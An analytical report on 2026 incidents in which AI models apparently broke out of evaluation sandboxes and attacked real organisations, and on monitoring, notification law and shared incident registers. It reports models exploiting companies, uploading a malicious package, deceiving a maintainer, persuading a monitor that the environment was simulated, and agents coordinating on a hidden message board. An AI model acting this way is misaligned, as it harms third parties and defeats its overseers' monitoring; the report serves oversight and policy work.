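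A network alarm monitors traffic rather than the model. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, the anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found malicious code that the agent had submitted on GitHub. Within an hour of the alarm, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

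AISI responded quickly, but the alarm came late, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Detection also depended partly on luck, because the agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Ordinary web traffic to GitHub might not have looked unusual in a test where agents were supposed to download tools. AISI acknowledges that the alarm came from general monitoring, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

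Outsiders' defences can also catch a model, but this may not alert the people running the test. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular learned of the incident from the removal, presumably because PyPI had no sign that the package came from a lab's evaluation. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July post, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

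The remaining method is to review transcripts, the records of what a model wrote, did and saw during a run. A review comes too late to stop the run, but it can uncover old incidents. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Sampling usually catches common problems but often misses rare ones. If a reviewer checks one run in ten at random, they have a 90% chance of missing an incident confined to a single run, like the one involving Mythos 5. They would still miss the attack that Claude Opus 4.7 repeated in four separate runs about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Anthropic did not say how large its samples were.

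### Permitted and forbidden attacks look alike

In a hacking test, a legitimate attempt to guess a simulated server's password may differ only in the address from a break-in at a real company. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the fictional target shares its name with a real company, so the name can't be used to tell them apart either.

A monitor therefore has to be told which targets are allowed, and Anthropic now asks evaluators to give it the scope of the exercise. In the four incidents at Irregular, Anthropic's prompts did not define a scope, so someone would first have had to write one for the monitor to enforce.

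Monitoring is even harder because real incidents are rare. Irregular says they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a monitor catches every real break-in but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones. A person would have to investigate every alarm, and would probably read the last few less carefully than the first. Irregular's complaint about existing tools implies a far higher rate of false alarms.

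Containment failures are much easier to detect on a closed network, because any contact with an outside address is a failure. On an open network, the monitor has to judge each action, and the model's own description of its actions can mislead the monitor.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the three incidents from its July post. One kind reviewed transcripts afterwards, checking the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught two of the incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model had argued at length that its environment was simulated and the monitor accepted the argument. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would also have stopped two of the three.

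Anthropic's new live monitors did better and caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch. The monitors may do less well against a kind of escape that Anthropic has not seen.

Ending the run after an alarm, as Anthropic asks evaluators to do, is safer than reminding the model of the rules and letting it continue. Continuing would save a long and expensive test, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that it is unsafe. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

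### Anthropic's two reviews

Anthropic began its first review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July.

To work that quickly, Anthropic relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, which had not yet begun. The transcripts included the January incident.

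Anthropic missed the January incident because it had left the transcript out of its review. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed the incident, and the exact figure made the review look more complete than it was.

For its second review, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from training. The search had two stages:

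1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts for harmful behaviour.

The second review found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder cases. The result also depends on Claude's judgement of other Claude models' transcripts, and Anthropic's tests had shown that a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Still, the second review was far more thorough than the first, and finding all four known incidents again is some evidence that it worked.

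The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could run a search on the scale of Anthropic's, and that Anthropic still did not find the January incident until August.

### From event to publication

The table shows how long each stage took in the Irregular and UK AISI cases. The dates for Meta come partly from Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and those for Google partly from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

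| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | Irregular and the affected organisations: 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic at Irregular, fourth incident | January | August, by Anthropic | Affected parties: by 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI at Irregular | No date given | By 29 July | OpenAI: 29 July; affected outsiders: by 4 August | 4 August |
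| Meta at Irregular | No date given | By late July | Meta: late July | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google at Irregular | May | By late July | Google: late July; affected companies: no date given | 18 September, after a press report |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | OpenAI: 3 August; GitHub: before publication | 4 August |

In the Irregular cases with known dates, most of the delay in notifying anyone came from detection. Anthropic's April incidents were discovered about three months after they happened, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days later. A monitor that raised an alarm during the run could have allowed notification months earlier, whereas sending notices faster after discovery would have made little difference to those organisations.

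The delay harms outsiders even after the model has stopped. A company that does not know about a break-in has no reason to change its passwords or look for missing records. It also cannot warn customers whose data was taken. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from the company it attacked, so that company's customers also had an interest in prompt notice.

The four labs' cases at Irregular came to light through a chain of disclosures. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told the other affected labs. The similar detection dates in the table therefore don't show that several companies had good monitoring. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the open connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

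#### Google's decision not to publish

Google learned of its case in late July and said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. According to The Irish Times, Google did not think disclosure was necessary because its models had not damaged the three companies, and it had made sure all three knew what had happened.

Google says it notified the victims, which matters more than telling the public. Publicizing an incident can help others identify a company with weak security before that company has fixed the problem. Irregular had already alerted the other affected labs, so Google would not have needed to make an announcement in August to warn them.

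But damage is a poor test for deciding whether to publish, because containment had failed whether or not Gemini caused damage. Under Google's test, a lab would not publish any near misses, including those that other evaluators could most easily learn from. AISI also found no resulting harm in its own case, but it published a report a week after the alarm.

Meta's timing is harder to judge. It confirmed its case the day The Information reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. But Irregular had told Meta only about a week earlier, so Meta may have been preparing its own announcement.

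### Who received notice

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. AISI took longer, containing its incident on 28 July but not telling OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. It may have wanted to establish what had happened before notifying OpenAI, and only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions involved OpenAI's model. But a lab may have the same model in tests elsewhere, so an early warning is useful even if it is incomplete. Anthropic and AISI have not said in their accounts when Anthropic learned of the AISI incident.

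Any duty to tell the lab would normally come from a contract or access agreement, and most of these are private. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes", which suggests that its existing arrangements were not clear enough.

Anthropic first saw suspicious transcripts on Thursday 23 July but, by its own account, notified the vendor, Irregular, on Monday 27 July. If Irregular knew nothing before then, another customer's model could have spent the weekend on the same open network. A two-line message on Thursday asking Irregular to check its internet settings would have been enough to get the network closed. However, Anthropic describes the review as a collaboration with Irregular, so the two may have been in informal contact earlier.

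On the day it notified Irregular, Anthropic notified the three organisations it had identified, and by September it had notified all affected parties. It also reported the malicious package to PyPI, with technical details for recognising it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors scanning new packages. It is unclear whether its "affected parties" include the owners of all these systems or only the company whose database the model entered.

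OpenAI wrote that the affected outsiders had received notice, but not who had sent it. Meta told reporters that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, but did not say in its quoted statements whether anyone notified the service's owner. Irregular says in general terms that it made sure the affected parties knew.

AISI's case involved individuals as well as companies. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the model had interacted with. Notifying them would have been difficult without GitHub's help, because an evaluator may have only a person's username.

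Irregular told all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat. Only Irregular was in a position to notify them all, since a lab does not necessarily know who else uses its vendor. The public accounts do not show whether Irregular also warned customers whose models had run on an open connection without attacking anybody. Those customers would have had good reason to search their transcripts too.

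A Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The article does not identify the authorities or give a date. Anthropic's July post and OpenAI's August post do not mention notifying any authorities.

Irregular also wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. A transcript can contain a victim's passwords, a vendor's test material and a lab's unreleased work. If the parties don't negotiate who may read it until after a break-in, the victim may have to wait for details it needs.

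### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Under the provisions reproduced by CounselStack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

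The duty is narrower than its name suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

A legislative analysis reposted by California Compute (2025) adds a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

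None of the failures at Irregular or AISI clearly fits. No one has reported a death or injury, and the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 used deception against an open-source maintainer, not against Anthropic. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents at Irregular. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the trigger more loosely as "injuries or damages", which could suggest that a hacked database is enough.

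SB 53 would exclude these failures even if they had happened at the lab. The law places the reporting duty on the model's developer, so an escape from a vendor's machines could still count if it injured someone. But the vendor does not have to report under the same provision unless it is also a frontier developer. If it tells the lab late, the lab discovers the incident late, and the 15 days to report start later.

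New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 cases. Like California's law, it is aimed at developers rather than the firms that test their models.

European law may apply more broadly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model copying a European company's user records might count as a serious incident even if no one was injured.

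However, the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations that it runs before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer could argue that a test connected to the real internet lost the exemption. Another could respond that nobody intended the test to take place in the real world. The Act does not make clear whether an accidental connection counts as real-world testing.

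The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, has more precise deadlines. Signatories must submit an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The code could require quick notice of an escape at a vendor, but only if the incident counts as serious and the exemption for testing does not apply.

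### OpenAI's proposed duty of written notice

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, OpenAI repeated its call for mandatory disclosure in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post that urges Congress to adopt national safety rules and sets out the conditions for notice.

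The proposal would require a developer to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" if, during development or evaluation, its model were to circumvent another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information. The duty falls on the model's developer, with no exception for tests on a vendor's computers, so it appears to cover failures like those at Irregular.

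Opus 4.7's attack would almost certainly qualify, because the model exploited a company's security weaknesses and deleted records. Mythos 5's use of stolen credentials to enter a security company's database would almost certainly qualify too. Google's case would depend on whether Gemini's access was material. The attempted attack on an open-source project during AISI's test would probably not qualify, because the maintainer refused the code.

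The proposed notice would fill a gap, since SB 53 requires reports to the state and only after much worse harm. But OpenAI does not define "prompt", and the notice would go only to affected parties, so a vendor's other customers would have no right to it even if their models were running on the same faulty network. Lehane separately supports reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, but says OpenAI is still working out which ones the rules should cover.

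OpenAI has a commercial interest in the details. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly monitoring rules could protect established firms from smaller rivals, though the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI wants national safety requirements to apply only to the few labs at the frontier. That would answer part of the objection, at least until a smaller company reaches the frontier.

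A duty of notice alone would discourage labs from looking for incidents. As The Next Web notes, reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, so a lab that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. OpenAI's proposals partly avoid this problem by also requiring labs to monitor their models. In an outside evaluation, though, the vendor may hold the network logs, and the lab can monitor them only if the vendor shares them.

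## Shared registers of incidents

A notice reaches only the people the sender thinks to tell. With a shared register, a lab or vendor files its account of a containment failure once, and every member can find it.

A shared register might have made a difference in July 2026. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that Claude Mythos 5 had got out during a test at Irregular. The next day, UK AISI began its own test of Mythos 5 with an open internet connection. As a separate evaluator, AISI was not an obvious recipient for a warning, but a short register entry on the Friday could have given it a reason to reconsider the open connection. Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, though neither appears to have said so.

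A register would also make counts easier to compare. Anthropic counts incidents, while Irregular counts underlying issues. If every entry listed faults, runs and outside organisations separately, Irregular would have to state the number of faults, and the two companies would have less to disagree about.

### Who reports, and what

The most detailed design so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, released for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors.

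According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE would be open to a range of participants, including companies that build or deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Evaluation vendors could presumably join. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". That restriction makes sense for a regulator but is awkward for AISI, which ran one of the tests that failed and would have had an incident to report.

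A register for evaluators has to accept reports from both vendors and their customers, because the vendor controls the network but a customer discovered the open connection at Irregular. Reports from outsiders would also help. An entry from PyPI about Mythos 5's malicious package might have led Anthropic or Irregular to recognise it sooner. An evaluator that tests an open model such as Kimi K3 may be the only party that knows about a failure. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently require independent incident reporting.

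SAFE members would report any case in which an AI system gets into a third party's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report an event even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

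A company that sets its own threshold for reporting incidents can set it too high. OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and the company did not disclose this because it did not regard it as a security incident, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

SAFE's deadlines may be too late to prevent a second failure. Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, but would have four business days to send SAFE a first confidential report. Anthropic saw its first suspicious transcripts on 23 July, so it would have had until 29 July, the day after AISI shut down its own test. Four business days is reasonable for an account of what happened, but a register meant to stop the next failure also needs a one-line alert on the first day.

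The hardest choice is who may see the vendor's name. Companies will probably report more candidly if the register removes names, but a lab that reads "a vendor left a connection open" cannot tell whether it uses that vendor. The operator could keep the name and share it only with the vendor's other customers. To do this, it would need each vendor's customer list, which vendors may not want to provide.

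### A sample entry

Suppose a vendor's engineer discovers that a sandbox meant to be closed has had internet access for ten days, and finds from the logs that no model used the connection. The entry below is invented, including its numbers.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Near miss: environment open, no outside contact | All members |
| Discovery | 12 November 2026, through a connection test before a run | All members |
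| Start of the fault | 2 November, when an engineer rebuilt the machines | All members |
| Cause | The build script applied the firewall rules to IPv4 traffic but not to IPv6 | All members |
| Vendor and configuration | Vendor's name; version 4.2 of its network setup | Operator and the vendor's customers |
| Runs on this configuration | 340, for two labs | Operator; each lab sees its own |
| Models | Two unreleased models with classifiers off | Operator; each lab sees its own |
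| Outside contact | None in the network logs, which cover all ten days | All members |
| Repair | Corrected script; on 13 November, test connections from every machine failed as intended | All members |
| Notices | Both labs, 12 November | Operator and the vendor's customers |
| Evidence | Logs and test results, which the vendor keeps for two years | On request, under terms agreed beforehand |

Without a register, this episode would probably end once the script was corrected. The model harmed nobody outside, so there is no victim to notify, and the reporting laws in California and the EU cover much worse events. Another vendor could then make the same IPv6 mistake.

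Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published" (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Infosecurity Magazine). The sample entry describes an open environment that no agent probed, which is even less visible. A register that only covers model behaviour would miss it, so a register for evaluators should also make open environments reportable.

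### What exists in December 2026

No operating register appears to collect reports of containment failures at evaluators. This finding is based on published descriptions of the arrangements below and news coverage up to late November 2026. The search did not cover individual entries in the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, and it could not have found private arrangements between labs.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

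The Frontier Model Forum comes closest in membership. All its member firms signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its director, Meserole (2026), listed the members in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four labs whose models got out at Irregular were therefore already in the agreement. In the public accounts, though, it was Irregular that alerted the other labs.

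The agreement's scope may explain this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The examples of vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, and the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. These mostly concern attacks on models, so members would have to read the categories broadly to include a model attacking people from a vendor's network.

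Outsiders cannot tell how members read them, or how often they share anything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum also treats reporting after an incident as a separate activity, in which information typically goes only from industry to an authority. For a shared register to work, that information would have to reach other labs and their evaluators.

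#### Open databases and official channels

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in 2024. Anyone can report an attack or accident, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. MITRE describes the incidents as occurring in "operational" systems, so it is unclear whether an incident involving a pre-release model in a test would qualify.

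Anyone can read the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The database takes public submissions, mostly of press reports, and the monitor uses software to gather cases from the news. Both can therefore record the break-ins that became public in 2026, but they are unlikely to include an open sandbox that nobody wrote about.

Governments that receive incident reports do not necessarily share the lessons. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that California officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during evaluation. It also wants regulators to specify which data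 developers must preserve.

#### SAFE and other proposals since the summer

SAFE appears to still be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments, and there is no sign that it has launched. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations in August, but Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that Nvidia has since handed the alliance to the foundation. This may make it easier for Nvidia's customers and competitors to join.

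| Arrangement | Members or contributors | What it takes in | Who can read it | Entries on failures at evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Members | Unknown |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit | Attacks on and accidents with operational AI systems | Trusted contributors | Unknown |
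| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit | Harm or near harm, largely from press reports | Everyone | Not counted |
| OECD monitor | None; software collects cases | Incidents and hazards in the news | Everyone | Not counted |
| California and EU reporting | Developers; the public too in California | Serious incidents, as each law defines them | Authorities | Unknown |
| SAFE (draft) | Open to most kinds of organisation | Unauthorised access, data breaches, some near misses | SAFE, with some public reports | None, as it has not launched |

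OpenAI set up its own disclosure scheme in September. Any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for its publication, though technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The first six reports are useful, but OpenAI alone chooses what to include and does not present them as a complete account.

The White House accord that six companies signed that month does not include a shared register among its four commitments, according to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Either group could create a register.

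In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The sample entry would probably not count as significant. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot between willing countries that would include near misses. He suggested first agreeing on common incident categories and on what information to share. That is probably the right place to start, because countries can't pool their reports usefully if they classify incidents differently. A joint call from Paris in November also backed better incident reporting, but the public directory it envisaged was for evaluation results, according to Libnanews'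 *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Aviation's confidential reports

SAFE's backers and Wong both cite aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff use it to report mistakes and close calls, and they file roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year.

People report because doing so is safer for them than staying silent. NASA collects the reports but cannot punish anyone, because enforcement is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the company newsletter TinyFish (2026), NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

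SAFE has copied less of NASA's system than its backers suggest. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows that system, with the harness as the flight recorder. But flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who in the United States work for a different agency from NASA. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports, and SAFE so far offers people who report no waiver in return. TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance itself. That may change, since the draft calls for independent governance with no single vendor in control.

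Anonymity would also be harder to achieve than in aviation, because only a few vendors run hacking tests for frontier labs, while thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake. Anyone in the field who read about an incident involving a fictional company with a real company's name would think of Irregular. With so few vendors, a register for evaluators would also be of little use for statistics. It would work more like a list of safety alerts, and even a dozen good entries a year could be worth having.

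### Objections to sharing

Companies have good reason to worry about liability. SAFE's draft does not limit the legal rights of regulators and affected parties, so TinyFish warns that a victim's lawyers could demand the records that a member preserves. However, the logs usually exist anyway, and a court can order a company to produce them whether or not it has filed a report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia led the proposal, and the two labs that had disclosed the most by then were not members.

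Near misses make this easier, because no outsider has suffered a loss they could claim for. A government could promise not to penalise vendors for open sandboxes they report promptly. GovAI recommends piloting this kind of safe harbour. Hurel and colleagues suggest putting safe-harbour terms for good-faith research into testing contracts. Those terms could stop a lab from suing its evaluator, but they would not bind an outsider whose database a model had entered.

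Competition law is a further obstacle. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If four labs read the same entry about a vendor and all dropped it, the vendor might allege a boycott. An independent operator that records facts and leaves each lab to draw its own conclusions would reduce this risk, though lawyers would still want to check the rules.

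Labs may also fear revealing an unreleased model's abilities to rivals. The useful lesson from most containment failures at a vendor is about the network, so the sample entry does not need the model's name, score or reasoning.

The information could also help attackers, especially if an entry names an open sandbox or a company with weak security. The register's operator can withhold those details until someone has fixed the problem, as security researchers routinely do with software flaws. Krell argues that this practice does not suit AI agents, because an agent's bad behaviour cannot be patched. He is right about behaviour, but an open sandbox can be fixed, so failures at evaluators should be easier to handle than most agent incidents.

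### Irregular's proposal for sharing transcripts

Investigators need the transcripts, not just a short entry, to explain why a model behaved as it did. Irregular has called for an agreement on sharing transcripts, "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time", but has not published any terms.

Such a framework would need rules for who can approve the release of a transcript, how to remove live passwords and personal data without destroying the evidence, and how long a recipient may keep its copy. It should also cover whether a recipient may rerun the model from a point in the transcript, as Anthropic did. Usually only the lab can provide the model, so an investigator with only the transcript could read what happened but not test why it happened.

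SAFE's draft would have members preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, which is roughly what an investigator would need. But a central store of working credentials would attract thieves. It would be safer to leave the evidence with whoever holds it and put only a reference in the register, as in the sample entry.

The parties could write most of these terms into testing contracts before a register exists. Irregular is well placed to propose them because models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain, and comparing the transcripts could show whether the labs' models behaved differently in the same situation.

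## What surveys, disclosures and outside reviews show

No published survey appears to show how many evaluators block outgoing traffic, check that their tests are sealed, report escapes or share records of them. The closest surveys mostly cover how much access evaluators get to a model. Outside reviewers have seen much more of the labs' own systems than of their vendors'. Anthropic and Irregular have published figures on how often models got out, but these don't show how often the network was open.

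### What the surveys ask

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether independent organisations had tested a particular model before release, what access they had and for how long, what they could publish, how many queries they could send, and whether the lab kept records. It did not ask about network access, isolation checks, escape notices or incident registers. The institute published answers to these questions from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, but no response rate.

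xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Zhipu answered yes, but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so it may have been describing a plan. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. Pattern Labs had tested OpenAI's o3 model on evading detection, attacking simulated networks and exploiting software flaws.

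Zhipu and OpenAI both reported giving evaluators a model with its safety filters off, and OpenAI had also provided a helpful-only version. The survey recorded this testing with reduced safeguards a year before the failures at Irregular became public, but it did not record what measures kept the models contained during the tests.

Its question about records is the most relevant to containment. Zhipu said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records of their sessions. OpenAI offered not to keep them if evaluators asked and it was technically feasible. Evaluators have good reason to want this, because the records reveal their test questions. But if a lab keeps no records, it cannot search a year later for an escape and has to rely on the evaluator to do so.

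Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scores companies on what they disclose, so a high score does not necessarily mean good practice. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, begins with 18 indicators about training data, and Anthropic scored on three of them. One of the 18 covers how a company's data workers are paid and protected, and a company can earn that point by disclosing that it does not know. If an indicator on containment worked the same way, a lab could earn the point by disclosing that it had never checked its vendor's network.

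The 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues bases its account of current practice on public evaluation reports from labs and evaluators, along with existing standards and recommendations. It did not survey companies either. The paper defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. These levels cover what the lab gives the evaluator, but not what the model can reach through the evaluator's network. A review of public reports could hardly have filled this gap, because the reports seldom mention containment.

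Hurel and colleagues gathered opinions from 39 experts, including people from frontier labs, in workshops held from October to December 2025. Workshops can identify problems that a questionnaire would miss, but the experts were not a random sample, and the paper gives no count of how many evaluators use a given control. It also does not cover open models such as Kimi K3 or evaluations by government regulators.

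*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports that a systematic review of evaluation practices was informing a Delphi exercise to find out which evaluation standards experts agree on. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's earlier answers. Even if they all agreed that tests should be sealed, this would not show that anyone does so in practice.

| Instrument | Date | Sample and response rate | Bearing on the four practices |
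|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, company survey | July 2025 | Three companies' answers; no rate given | No questions on them in the part about outside testing |
| Stanford CRFM, transparency index | December 2025 | One report per company; not an opinion survey | Scores disclosure, not practice |
| Charnock and colleagues | January 2026 | Public documents; no respondents | Access levels do not cover the evaluator's network |
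| Hurel and colleagues | May 2026 | 39 experts; no rate, since they were not surveyed | Recommends some related controls but does not count their users |
| *Evaluation Cards*, Delphi exercise | In progress in June 2026 | No figures given | Measures agreement, not use |

A short, useful survey could ask each lab when someone last tried to make an outside connection from each vendor's environment, who tried, and what happened. The answers would also show which labs had never arranged such a test.

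### What outside reviewers could see

METR's investigation of the four Anthropic incidents comes closest to an independent check of a failure at a vendor. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from during and outside the incident period, and to let its employees share confidential information. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement ran for eight weeks and the two sides could extend it. Eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September would have ended on 4 November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by December.

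On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. It still shows what METR's access can involve. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks but made redactions that limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

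Anthropic's account of the terms for the incident investigation covers its own transcripts and staff but does not mention Irregular's machines. METR could tell from a transcript that a command had reached a real website. It would need Irregular's records, which Irregular would have to agree to provide, to learn which firewall rule was missing, when someone had last changed the settings, or whether another lab's model had used the same connection.

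Anthropic has released the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so outsiders can judge whether the signs of a real network were as clear as Anthropic now says. But the transcript covers only one of the seven runs, and Anthropic chose which one to release.

#### The review at OpenAI

METR's other major investigation concerned the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked unpaid on site at OpenAI for six days, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They had access to OpenAI, so their findings are not evidence about any vendor's network.

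About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A test that only looks for a route to the internet could miss this kind of channel between agents.

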